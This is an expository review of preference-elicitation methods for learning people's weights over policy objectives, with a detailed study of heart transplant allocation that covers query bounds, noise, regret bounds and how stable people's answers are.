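The first term is the number of rounds multiplied by the number of comparisons per round. The number of profiles grows like (1/ε)^d, so halving it repeatedly takes about d log(1/ε) rounds. Each round sorts a sample, which takes about k log k comparisons, where k is the conic dimension and is also of order d log(1/ε).

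Any algorithm that always reaches the required accuracy needs Ω(d log(1/ε)) questions in the worst case. There are about (1/ε)^(d−1) weight vectors far enough apart to need different estimates. Each question has three possible answers, so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different sequences of answers. If 3^Q is smaller than the number of these vectors, two people whose weights need different estimates will give identical answers, and the algorithm will be wrong about at least one of them.

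The two bounds are far apart. For six objectives and ε = 0.05, the upper bound is about 930 questions plus the first 30, if the unknown constant is one and the logarithms are natural. The lower bound, from the counting argument, is about 14, again ignoring constants. The upper bound shows that the questions must end, but it doesn't predict how many a survey will need. It also doesn't show that the hybrid is faster than sieving alone, because it is the bound for sieving with the first phase added. The evidence for the hybrid's speed comes from simulations.

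These guarantees assume that the person has a linear utility function and answers every question correctly. The limit also applies only to the average number of questions over the algorithm's random samples, so an unlucky participant could be asked more.

### What linearity buys and what it costs

A much weaker assumption would be that utility is *monotone*, meaning that more of any objective never makes a profile worse. But monotone preferences can be almost arbitrary. With six objectives, there are 20 profiles on the sphere that score 0.577 on three objectives and zero on the others. A person might be satisfied only by profiles that are at least as good as a particular one of these 20 on every objective, and be indifferent among all the rest. No other profile on the sphere would satisfy them. They would answer "too close to call" to any question that didn't include the right profile, so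 the computer would have to keep guessing.

Ten questions could cover all 20 combinations, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as objectives are added. With 22 objectives, as in the kidney study, there are 705,432 ways to choose half of them. Similarly, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that for two people with monotone utilities, finding the profile with the highest total utility takes a number of questions that grows exponentially with d, even if the algorithm is allowed to fail a third of the time.

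This proof is a good reason to assume some structure, but not linearity in particular. It relies on all-or-nothing preferences that few people have, and many formulas lie between a weighted sum and an arbitrary monotone function. Part of the case for linearity is practical. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) points out that computers can learn non-linear utilities, but the software that solves large combinatorial problems often cannot optimise them.

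A weighted sum cannot represent minimum standards, objectives that matter only in combination, or diminishing returns. For example, raising survival from 50% to 60% adds as much to the sum as raising it from 85% to 95%.

Linearity also affects how hesitation is interpreted. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish people who don't care which option wins from people who care a great deal but have conflicting priorities. In their simulations, forcing undecided people to choose reduced accuracy substantially on some measures and modestly on others. Letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when they didn't say whether it came from conflict or indifference.

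The algorithm for heart transplants lets people answer "too close to call", but it takes this to mean that the two utilities are nearly equal. If the person in the worked example had given that answer to the first question, with δ = 0.01, the computer would have narrowed w₁ to between 0.476 and 0.524. That is reasonable if the person is indifferent, but if they are torn between saving more lives and treating people equally, the algorithm produces a very precise estimate of a trade-off they declined to make.

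Flanigan and Si also show that questions about single cases can miss priorities that apply to a whole rule, such as not placing most of the harm on one group. Questions about outcome profiles largely avoid this problem if the designers include the relevant group results in the objectives.

### Tests on simulated people

Zilberstein and colleagues compared the algorithms on simulated people with six objectives. For each target error ε, they used the same 20 randomly drawn weight vectors and stopped after 250 questions.

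When the answers contained no errors, random questions did not reach the target within that limit. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions for the smaller values of ε, while cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer than either, so each phase makes up for a weakness in the other.

The hybrid also needed fewer questions than a method based on minimax regret. The team had to adapt that method because regret over a particular menu can be small while the weights remain very uncertain, as they did after the answer "A is better than B" in the earlier example. They instead measured regret over the whole sphere, where it equals half the squared error in the weights, so an error of 0.05 corresponds to a regret of 0.00125.

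The strongest rival was a method from *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024), which needed almost exactly as many questions as the hybrid. It runs a binary search on one weight at a time. The computer constructs a question that splits the weight's possible range roughly in half, keeps the half that fits the answer, and repeats this until the range is narrow enough to move on to the next weight. The last weight needs no questions because the weights sum to one. With error-free answers, this takes O(d log(√d/ε)) questions, which is close to the theoretical minimum and a much better guarantee than the hybrid has.

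Binary search is fragile, however. If a person whose weight is 0.7 wrongly indicates that it is below 0.5, the computer will spend the remaining questions on that weight searching the wrong half. Ge and colleagues therefore have a second version that repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. This is a sound way to handle random errors, but few officials would tolerate the repetition, and a person who remembers their first answer may give it again.

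To test the effect of errors, Zilberstein and colleagues added random noise between −δ and δ to the utility of one profile in each question, with ε fixed at 0.05. The binary search deteriorated most as δ increased, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower. This was a main reason they chose the hybrid for real participants. The comparison is probably with the version of binary search meant for error-free answers, since the other version repeats questions and would have needed far more of them than the hybrid. It shows that the hybrid works better under noise when both methods use a similar number of questions.

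The hybrid coped better, but its estimates could still be inaccurate. At δ = 0.1, its error was below 0.35. An error of 0.35 is an angle of about 20 degrees, which in the two-objective example could turn weights of (0.7, 0.3) into (0.51, 0.49). Noise of δ = 0.1 is severe, given that the profiles in a first-phase question are only 0.3 apart. But the simulation tested only a mild kind of error, which could reverse an answer only when the two utilities were close. It did not include people misreading a question or changing their minds about what mattered.

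The poor result for random questions fits a more general finding by Ge and colleagues about data that someone else collected. If one option in every pair is better on all objectives, everyone gives the same answers, and no number of answers will reveal the weights. A model may still predict answers to similar questions very well. An agency planning a policy search therefore cannot judge old survey answers only by how well a model predicts them.

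### Keeping a probability for every utility function

*Bayesian elicitation* gives each possible utility function a probability, whereas the methods so far treat weights as either possible or impossible. The computer starts with a prior distribution, which represents the assumptions made before the first question, and updates it after every answer using Bayes' rule. An answer that conflicts with certain weights makes them less likely without ruling them out, so later answers can correct a mistake. The computer can then ask the question expected to reduce uncertainty most.

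This handles human error more naturally than a fixed margin does, and can even learn from it. If the model accurately predicts how often people make mistakes when two options are close, the rate at which they contradict themselves shows how large the difference in utility is. But the results depend on the prior and the model of errors, and the calculations can be slow. Zilberstein and colleagues also object that a probability distribution gives no guarantee for the worst case.

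Bayesian methods can learn nonlinear utilities, and linear cutting-plane methods could be extended to do so too. *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth, 2016) models utility as the product of rising curves, one for each objective. A curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply can represent a minimum standard, because a profile that falls short of it gets a utility close to zero whatever its other results. The computer keeps probability distributions over the shapes of the curves, and the user compares the two profiles whose difference in utility is most uncertain.

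Dewancker and colleagues tested this on simulated people, with ten questions per objective. They scored how well the learned utility ranked 10,000 new profiles, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The score was 0.86 for a person who wanted to maximise x₁ + 2x₂, and 0.69 for one who wanted to minimise the first objective while keeping the second above 0.6. It fell to 0.33 for a person with minimum or maximum limits on two objectives. So even when a formula can express a minimum standard, a short questionnaire may not be enough to learn it. One difficulty is that two profiles that both break the limits count as equally bad, so comparing them gives little information about where the limits are.

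The more recent *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also allows for people who don't apply one consistent trade-off. Its method keeps probabilities for several weight vectors at once, and different answers from the same person can reflect different vectors. This could suit someone who puts survival first in some comparisons and fairness first in others. The agency would still have to decide how to combine that person's sets of priorities before it could search for a single policy. The method uses a Chebyshev utility instead of a weighted sum, so the utility depends on whichever objective does worst after weighting.

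## A test on heart transplant allocation

Utah Business (2026) reports that US surgeons transplant about 4,500 hearts a year, more than ever before, and that over 3,700 people were still on the waiting list in 2025. Experts wrote the current allocation rule by hand. It gives each adult one of six statuses, based mainly on medical urgency, and combines status with blood match and distance from the donor to make 68 tiers. For example, a status 4 patient within 250 nautical miles of the donor comes before an otherwise similar status 3 patient 400 miles away. The rule ranks patients within a tier by waiting time.

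Zilberstein and colleagues tried the search approach on this problem from start to finish and compared the resulting policy with the current one.

### Continuous distribution

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, has its own plan to replace the tiers, called *continuous distribution*. Each patient gets points for factors such as medical urgency, biology and how easily the organ can reach them, and the patient with the most points comes first. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) explains that this removes hard boundaries, which now put a patient 501 miles away in a lower tier than one 499 miles away. The network's board approved the framework for all organs in December 2018, and lung allocation already uses it.

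A points system needs weights, which the network gets partly from a survey method called the *analytic hierarchy process*. People compare two attributes at a time and, in the standard version, say how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose someone says that urgency matters twice as much as expected survival and four times as much as distance, and that survival matters three times as much as distance. These answers conflict slightly, because the first and third imply that urgency matters six times as much as distance. The method puts the ratios in a matrix and uses its principal eigenvector as a compromise, which gives weights of 0.56 for urgency, 0.32 for survival and 0.12 for distance.

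The heart survey was open to anyone and ran from January to March 2024. A participant who gives urgency a weight of 0.56 cannot know how many deaths that weight would prevent, because the number depends on who is waiting and which hearts arrive. Zilberstein and colleagues object to this confusion of means and ends.

The network planned to use more than the survey. OPTN (2024) describes using mathematical optimisation to refine the scales that turn a patient's attributes into points. According to OPTN (2025), the heart committee was drafting questions for a simulation of the new system on 1 July 2025. The simulation would have shown the committee how its weights affected outcomes, but only after people had given their views on attributes.

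That work stopped when HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, announced a pause on all new policy work for continuous distribution (*Modernization in Action*, 2025). The agency wanted the network to deal first with organs that go to patients out of the official order. Several members of the heart committee feared that the pause would harm patients (OPTN, 2025). In September the committee's chair said the pause should last months, up to roughly a year (OPTN, 2025), and the committee turned to exception requests and data collection.

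By mid-2026 there was no public sign of a restart for hearts. The board's May meeting dealt with continuous distribution only for lungs (OPTN, 2026), and the summary of its June meeting does not mention it (OPTN, 2026). Meanwhile, the weights in the lung system are in dispute. *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation*, by the advocacy group Lung Transplant Foundation, objects that the board moved points from height, antibody levels and blood type to "placement efficiency", against the unanimous advice of the lung committee. Officials can still change the weights after a survey, whatever it finds.

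### Six objectives and their weights

Zilberstein and colleagues chose six objectives with the help of clinical experts. Participants saw hypothetical outcome profiles in ordinary units, with yearly totals beside them. For example, the screen showed 2,324 deaths a year beside a waiting-list survival rate of 53.5%.

| Objective | What it measures | Scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
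| Life years gained | Extra years a recipient should live compared with staying on the list, per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Waiting-list survival | Patients without a transplant who survive a year after listing | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate | Patients who receive a heart within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Socio-economic access | Transplant rate for patients from distressed communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
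| Biological access | Transplant rate for patients with blood type O or antibodies that rule out over half of donors | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Travel | Distance from donor to recipient, where less is better | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each weight is the value of moving from one end of its scale to the other, so the weights mean little without the scales. Dividing each weight by the length of its scale gives the value of one unit, which allows the outcomes to be compared. With the mean weights, one more life year per donor is worth about 3.9 percentage points of waiting-list survival, or roughly 540 miles of travel. If the life-years scale had been half as long, the same preferences would have given life years half as much weight relative to the other outcomes.

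The standard deviations show a lot of disagreement. For biological access, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so some people must have cared about it far more than most did. The team averaged the weights to get one utility function for the group.

### Who answered

The 26 people who finished came from academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger and 15 lived in the Northeast of the United States. The team recorded none of them as Black. The team compares the number of participants with the number of large US transplant centres, but that doesn't show whether the participants think like transplant doctors or patients. The sample is adequate for testing whether the method works, but too small and unusual to settle what US heart transplant policy should aim for.

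Another 22 people, nearly half of those who started, gave up after 8.3 questions on average and never produced a utility function. Those who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74, plus ten more to check the result. If the people who quit found the trade-offs harder or more objectionable than the others did, the mean weights leave out their point of view. A committee whose members have a duty to take part might have fewer dropouts, but a public survey would probably have at least as many.

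### Predicting further answers

The ten extra questions were random pairs of profiles that the algorithm had not used. On average, each person's learned weights predicted 75.8% of their answers. This figure counts a "too close to call" answer as correct only if the model gave both profiles exactly the same utility, which almost never happens, so it is fairer to leave out the 12 "too close to call" answers. Accuracy on the rest was 80.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

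Most of the mistakes were on close pairs. If a prediction counts as correct whenever the model's preferred profile leads by no more than 0.1, agreement rises to 93.6%, again excluding ties. This is reassuring about large differences in utility, but 0.1 is a generous margin for judging policies, since the best policy in the study beat its nearest rival by only 0.011. With a margin of 0.01, agreement is 81.7%.

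The 80% figure is hard to judge. The study did not measure how often people would change their answers if asked the same question again, and this inconsistency limits how well any model could do. It also did not test how well the group's average weights, or equal weights for everyone, would have predicted each person's answers. If the averages had done nearly as well, asking each person 40 questions would have added little.

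The team compared the linear model with large language models, which can in principle capture minimum standards and other preferences that a weighted sum misses. Thirteen participants had explained at least one of their answers in writing. A language model received each person's earlier answers and explanations and predicted that person's extra answers. In a second version, it also received the linear model's weights and prediction. A third version used the linear model's prediction when the difference in utility was above 0.1 and the language model's prediction otherwise.

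| Language model | Answers and explanations only | With the linear model's prediction | Linear model for large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The linear model scored 82.3% for the same 13 people, and none of the nine language-model combinations did better. The best of them got about four fewer answers right out of 130, a difference that could easily be chance. This result is useful to an agency because the linear model is cheaper and an official can read its weights.

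It is weaker evidence that people's preferences are linear. A language model may miss a real pattern, and these were not the strongest models available. Fitting a non-linear utility function to the same answers would be a more direct test.

### Training the policy

Once the weights were settled, the team needed a policy that could allocate each heart as it arrived, without information about later donors and patients. They used a simulator based on US records of donors, patients joining and leaving the waiting list, and changes in patients' conditions. It covered only adults and required compatible blood types and a distance of at most 1,000 nautical miles between donor and patient.

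The training data came from January to March 2019. Because those months were over, a computer could use the data on all the hearts and patients at once to find the allocation with the highest utility, by solving an integer program (an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers). A neural network then learned to imitate those choices using only what was known at the time of each choice.

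The finished policy scores each compatible patient by adding a correction from the network to the number of life years the patient is expected to gain. The correction represents everything else in the utility function, including the value of keeping a patient on the list for a later heart. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. This method builds on the "potentials" of *FutureMatch* and uses the learned utility function as the goal.

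The team tested the policy on data from April to December 2019, which they had not used in training. They compared it with the current tiers and with a *greedy* policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years. A *hindsight optimum*, calculated with full knowledge of the test months, served as the upper limit.

| Result | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight optimum |
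|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Socio-economic access | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Biological access | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Ratio to hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

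The optimised policy did better than the current one on every measure except travel, which rose by a fifth. Almost anyone who accepts these figures would prefer the optimised policy, whatever exact weight they give each measure. The exception is someone who cares mainly about short journeys, perhaps because a heart survives for less than four hours outside the body.

### Where the gain comes from

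Applying the mean weights to the six scales reproduces the reported utilities, if each 1,000 miles of travel counts as minus one. This makes it possible to see what each objective contributed to the differences between policies:

| Objective | Current to optimised | Greedy to optimised | Optimised to hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | +0.121 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Waiting-list survival | +0.001 | 0.000 | +0.001 |
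| Transplant rate | +0.004 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| Socio-economic access | +0.011 | +0.008 | +0.002 |
| Biological access | +0.002 | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| Travel | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.016 |

Life years account for about 90% of the improvement over current policy. Participants cared almost as much about waiting-list survival, but it hardly affects the comparison because it was about 87% under every policy.

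So the case against the current tiers depends heavily on predicted life years. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. The team estimated this with Cox models, a standard statistical method for survival times, fitted to about 60,000 transplants and 120,000 waiting times.

The greedy and optimised policies use the predictions to choose patients, and the simulator uses the same predictions to score the result. Suppose two patients would each really gain eight years, but the model predicts 11 for one of them. Both policies will favour that patient, and the simulator will count three years that the patient would not gain. The current policy ignores the predictions, so it benefits much less from such errors. The records used to fit the models also ran to 2022 and so included the test period. For these reasons, the rise from 4.53 to 10.10 years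 is probably too large, though the study doesn't show by how much. Scoring the policies with a second model, fitted to different patients, would give some idea of the size of the error.

The simulation also holds people's behaviour fixed. Transplant centres can request a higher status for a patient whom the rules don't fit. OPTN's heart committee heard in September 2025 that review boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, mostly related to these requests, and the boards approve a large share. Under a policy that rewarded predicted life years, doctors would have reason to record and treat patients differently, and some hearts would still go to patients out of order.

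### What a ratio of 0.95 means

The main result is a *competitive ratio*, the policy's utility divided by that of the hindsight optimum. The ratio is 0.95 (0.441/0.466) for the optimised policy and 0.66 for current policy. These figures do not necessarily mean that current policy delivers two-thirds of what people want and the optimised policy nearly all of it.

But the ratio depends on where each scale has its zero, and people's answers don't determine where that is. A comparison between two profiles depends only on the difference between their utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility changes all the ratios but none of the preferences. In this study, a policy scores zero for life years if it gains five years per donor, and zero for waiting-list survival if half the patients die. The current policy gains fewer than five years per donor, so its life years lower its utility.

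If the scales for years and percentages started at zero instead, with each additional year or percentage point worth the same as before, the ratios would be 0.84 for current policy, 0.96 for greedy and 0.98 for the optimised policy. The participants' answers and the patients' outcomes would not change.

A better measure is the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves:

(utility of the policy − utility of current policy) / (utility of the hindsight optimum − utility of current policy).

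Constants and changes of units cancel out of this formula. The greedy policy closes 77% of the gap and the optimised policy 84%. A better policy could not close all of the remaining 16%, because part of it comes from knowing the future. About two-thirds of the remaining gap is due to travel, since the hindsight optimum is computed with knowledge of which patients will arrive and can match hearts to patients nearby.

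### The missing menu

The study didn't include a choice from a menu of fixed policies, so its results allow only a rough comparison of the two approaches. With the same weights, an agency choosing between only the current and greedy policies would have picked greedy, reaching a ratio of 0.92 and closing 77% of the gap. A single question about the two policies' profiles might have been enough to make that choice. Learning a full utility function and searching with it added 0.011 in utility, which closed another 7% of the gap.

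That small number means a real difference to patients. If about 1,000 patients a year come from distressed communities, as in the survey screens, the optimised policy would give hearts to about 54 more of them than greedy would. It would also give hearts to about 80 more of the roughly 2,500 patients who are hard to match biologically, though some patients belong to both groups. In exchange, about 3,500 donor hearts would yield some 380 fewer life years in total. A person with the mean weights would accept that loss, unlike someone who cared only about life years.

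A real menu would have more than two policies. The menus in the kidney and housing studies had 20 and 25, and an analyst could easily add versions of the greedy policy that give extra points to disadvantaged patients. One of these might come close to the optimised policy or beat it. But a committee's menu might contain nothing as good as the greedy policy, which relies on the same kind of prediction model as the optimised policy. The study does not show which is more likely. To find out, researchers would have to test a menu and a search with the same prediction models, answers and test months.

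### Asking people about the result

The test evaluated the outcome with the same utility function that guided the training. This is a fair test of whether the optimiser worked, but the participants never saw the finished policy's results or said whether they preferred them to the alternatives. The COVID-19 trial by Johnston and colleagues included that comparison, which would have taken one or two more questions here.

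The step matters because the policies' outcomes were quite different from the profiles people had compared. One question asked people to choose between profiles with waiting-list survival of 53.5% and 67.4%, while every policy in the simulation achieved about 87%. If people value each extra point less when survival is already high, weights learned from the lower range could be wrong for these policies. The ten extra questions came from the same broad range of hypothetical profiles, so they do little to test the weights in the narrow region where the policies differ.

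Zilberstein and colleagues also argue that a learned utility function can be reused when the feasible set changes. One such change came in September 2025, after the period in the simulation, when OPTN tightened the conditions under which patients with certain heart pumps qualify for status 2. But the team trained for one set of circumstances and tested on the nine months that followed. They did not test whether people would still like what the search found if the same weights were used for a different year, a different class of policies or a changed supply of hearts.

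## How accurate the answers must be and when they can be reused

Learned weights are never exactly right, so an agency that wants to reuse them for another year or another class of policies needs to know how much worse their errors could make the policy it chooses.

### A limit on the cost of wrong weights

Let w be a person's true weights, ŵ the estimated weights, and ε the largest possible distance between them. The *diameter* D of the feasible set is the greatest distance between any two feasible profiles. A search may not find the best policy, so let η be the most its result can fall short of the best utility under ŵ.

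If x* is the truly best profile and x̂ is the one the search finds, the regret is

w·(x* − x̂) = (w − ŵ)·(x* − x̂) + ŵ·(x* − x̂).

The last term is at most η, since x* cannot beat x̂ by more than that under the estimated weights. The term before it multiplies two vectors, so it cannot exceed the product of their lengths, which are at most ε and D. Therefore

regret ≤ εD + η.

The same bound applies to a menu, with D as the greatest distance between any two candidates. A computer can check every candidate, so η is zero. But the bound covers only regret relative to the other candidates, not relative to a better policy left off the menu.

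The bound often overstates the regret. In the quarter disc, D is √2. If the true weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the estimate is (0.6, 0.4), ε is 0.141 and the bound is 0.2, but the actual regret is only 0.013. The wrong weights move the choice a short way along a curved edge, and the gain in equal access offsets most of what the person loses on survival.

The bound can be almost exact when the front is flat. Suppose the best achievable profiles lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Unless the weights are equal, the best profile is one of the two ends. With estimated weights of (0.501, 0.499), (1, 0) appears best. If the true weights are (0.4, 0.6), that profile is worth 0.4 and (0, 1) is worth 0.6, so the regret is 0.2 and the bound is 0.202.

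For a choice between two particular policies, the distance between their profiles can replace D. In the heart transplant test, the optimised and greedy policies are about 0.107 apart on the six scaled objectives. The optimised policy leads by 0.022 when the mean weights have length one (the 0.011 reported earlier, doubled by the change of scale). Greedy could be truly better only if the weights were wrong by at least 0.022/0.107, or about 0.21. The current policy could be truly better than the optimised one only if the weights were wrong by at least 0.7.

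Zilberstein and colleagues aimed for an error of 0.05, which is more accurate than they needed to compare the optimised policy with either the greedy or the current one. In their simulations with heavy noise, the error stayed below 0.35. An error of that size could reverse the ranking of the optimised and greedy policies, but not the ranking of the optimised and current ones.

The bound does not account for errors in the predicted outcomes. If predicted life years were one year too high for the optimised policy and one year too low for the greedy policy, the comparison would shift by about 0.087, four times the optimised policy's lead. An agency may therefore gain more from better predictions than from asking more questions about values.

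### Low regret on one menu doesn't carry over

Suppose a menu contains only A = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), and a person prefers A to C. Their weight on survival, w₁, must be at least 0.5, so A is the right choice, with zero regret, and the agency can stop asking questions.

Then an analyst adds B = (0.6, 0.8). A is better than B only if w₁ is above two-thirds, but the person's answer is consistent with any w₁ from 0.5 to 1. If the weights are (0.5, 0.5), A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.7, so the largest possible regret of recommending A has risen from 0 to 0.2, although the person's values and answer have not changed.

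Zilberstein and colleagues say they learn the weights because a limit on regret for one feasible set generally fails for another, while a limit on the error in the weights does not depend on which policies are available. A new feasible set changes D and η in the bound, but not ε.

The agency has lost the guarantee here, but it still knows from the answer that w₁ is at least 0.5, so it can ask "A or B?" next. The guarantee holds when policies are withdrawn, as long as the recommended one remains, because removing alternatives cannot increase regret. Even if A is withdrawn, the old answer shows that B is better than C, since B is better whenever w₁ is above 0.25.

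With more objectives, comparing a fixed set of candidate policies can leave some weights unknown. If every candidate moved donor hearts the same distance, comparing them would not show how much people mind travel. The housing study had the same limitation. Its 17 weights, if they sum to one, can vary in 16 independent directions, and the seven answers the method needed restrict at most seven of them. In the other nine or more, only the designers' initial assumptions limit the weights. The seven answers were enough to choose from 25 policies, but they would be a poor basis for ranking a new policy that differed in those directions.

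### The same error under both approaches

Choosing from a menu can still give the right answer when the estimated weights are slightly wrong, because the same candidate wins for a range of weights. On the menu of A, B and C, B wins for any estimate of w₁ between 0.25 and 0.667. In a search over the quarter disc, every change in the estimate changes the result.

Suppose the estimate is (0.6, 0.4). The menu gives B, and the search gives (0.832, 0.555). Their values depend on the true weights:

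| True weights | Utility of B, from the menu | Utility of the search result | Best feasible utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.720 | 0.666 | 0.721 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.707 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.660 | 0.749 | 0.762 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.825 |

The menu does better when the true w₁ is below about 0.51, and the search does better above that. B does well in the first two rows because it happens to be the best profile in the whole disc for a person with w₁ of 0.43. For someone close to that, a coarse choice from the menu is better than a precise choice based on the wrong weights. For a person with weights of (0.7, 0.3), the menu's coarseness only makes the result worse.

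Over the whole disc, a search with an error of 0.1 in w₁ loses at most about 0.014. Choosing from the menu can lose 0.079 even when the weights are known exactly, as it does at w₁ = 2/3, where A and B tie. This comparison favors the search because the menu has only three policies and the front is curved.

On the flat front, an inaccurate estimate can hurt the search more than the menu. Suppose designers put two moderate policies on a menu, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). If the estimated weights are (0.501, 0.499) and the true weights are (0.4, 0.6), the menu yields 0.48 and the search 0.40. With an accurate estimate, the menu yields 0.52 and the search 0.60. Leaving out the extreme policies reduces both the possible gain and the loss from a wrong estimate.

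### Counting the questions fairly

The menu method needed seven questions to choose among 25 housing policies, while the search method needed about 40 to learn general weights for heart transplants. The seven-question figure comes from simulated respondents who made no mistakes, and the 40-question figure comes from real people. Zilberstein and colleagues also needed roughly 40 questions in simulation, so this difference in respondents isn't the main reason for the gap.

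Most of the gap comes from the task. If each question has three answers, three questions can produce 27 combinations of answers, just enough to tell 25 policies apart. The same counting argument gave a minimum of about 14 questions for six weights and an error of 0.05, ignoring constants. Each method therefore used two to three times its theoretical minimum.

A housing question is also harder to read than a heart question because it shows two policies with 17 attributes each, so seven questions contain 238 figures. Forty heart questions, with two profiles and six objectives each, contain 480. By that measure, the search takes about twice as much of people's attention, although it has nearly six times as many questions.

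If an agency reused no answers between menus and needed seven questions for each, learning general weights would save questions from the sixth menu onwards. In practice the savings would start later, since the answers about one menu also help with the next. People also have to finish the questionnaire, and Vayanos and colleagues note that surveys of this type usually stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring them. The 22 people who gave up on the heart survey had answered 8.3 questions on average, which would have been enough for the housing menu in simulation.

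### Whether people give the same answer twice

Neither approach can be more accurate than the answers it relies on. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how consistently people answer the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

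People answered more consistently when nearly everyone agreed on a pair. In the larger study, which had 52 participants, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three such pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested pairs. Only five participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

These figures overstate how consistent people would be on a retest. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, their answers to the same question on two different days will disagree about 24% of the time. Even a perfect model of what the person usually chooses would predict only 86% of their answers. The 80% accuracy of the heart study's linear weights looks better against that limit, although the study used random pairs of profiles, some of which must have been easy.

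Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one of the pairs. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. People mostly changed their answers when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for learning weights, because the close calls are also the most informative questions. It matters more for policy search than for choosing among fixed candidates, where picking the wrong one of two nearly equal policies loses little value. The cutting-plane method for general weights uses closer and closer comparisons by design, and it relies on the answers to rank policies that nobody has compared.

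A single wrong answer on a close call still does limited harm. In the worked example, the first question tests whether w₁ is above or below 0.5. A person whose true w₁ is 0.48 might easily get it wrong, but if they answer everything else correctly, the estimate settles at 0.5, an error of 0.02. If a person whose true w₁ is 0.3 misreads the question, the estimate would also settle at 0.5, an error ten times as large. Reliable answers therefore matter more on easy questions than on close calls.

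The team also fitted a separate model to each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable because 60 answers are too few to fit a model exactly. When a computer answered the same questions using a fixed rule, the models agreed on 88% to 89% of pairs. So people's inconsistency accounts for seven to nine points of the disagreement, and the rest comes from the fitting. Models of different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs. This is surprisingly close to the figure for one person, but the comparison is uneven because the models of different people had much more data, drawn from all of each person's sessions.

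### Noise, fatigue and changes of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, analysing 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person also agreed less as the time between sessions grew. This correlation was weak (−0.12), but allocation policies are used for much longer than two weeks.

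People differed widely around this average. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, how often they changed their answers and how much their fitted models changed between sessions. Of the 404, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both. Models trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group, partly because the researchers defined that group by its inconsistency. More important for planning, predictions for this group got worse as more questions passed since the training data in three of the four sessions tested, so these people's weights would be a bad basis for a policy search a year later.

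Whether an agency should follow such changes is unclear. The stable participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have grown tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they might have worked out what they cared about, which would favor their later ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

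In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation changed their opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules for some features, such as counting a feature only above a certain level.

Methods that adapt their questions to earlier answers are particularly vulnerable when people change their minds halfway through a questionnaire. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences changed after the first few questions. With few features, a Bayesian method recovered and soon did better than random questions. With many features and a drastic change, the adaptive methods did no better than random questions and sometimes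 worse, because they chose each question using answers that no longer applied.

In the same simulations, the Bayesian method's advantage depended on the type of noise. It kept its advantage when people made mistakes mainly between options they valued almost equally. When each answer came from a freshly drawn set of weights, it kept the advantage only if the weights varied little. It also did about as badly as asking random questions when the model had the wrong form, such as a linear model fitted to answers from people who reasoned with quite different rules.

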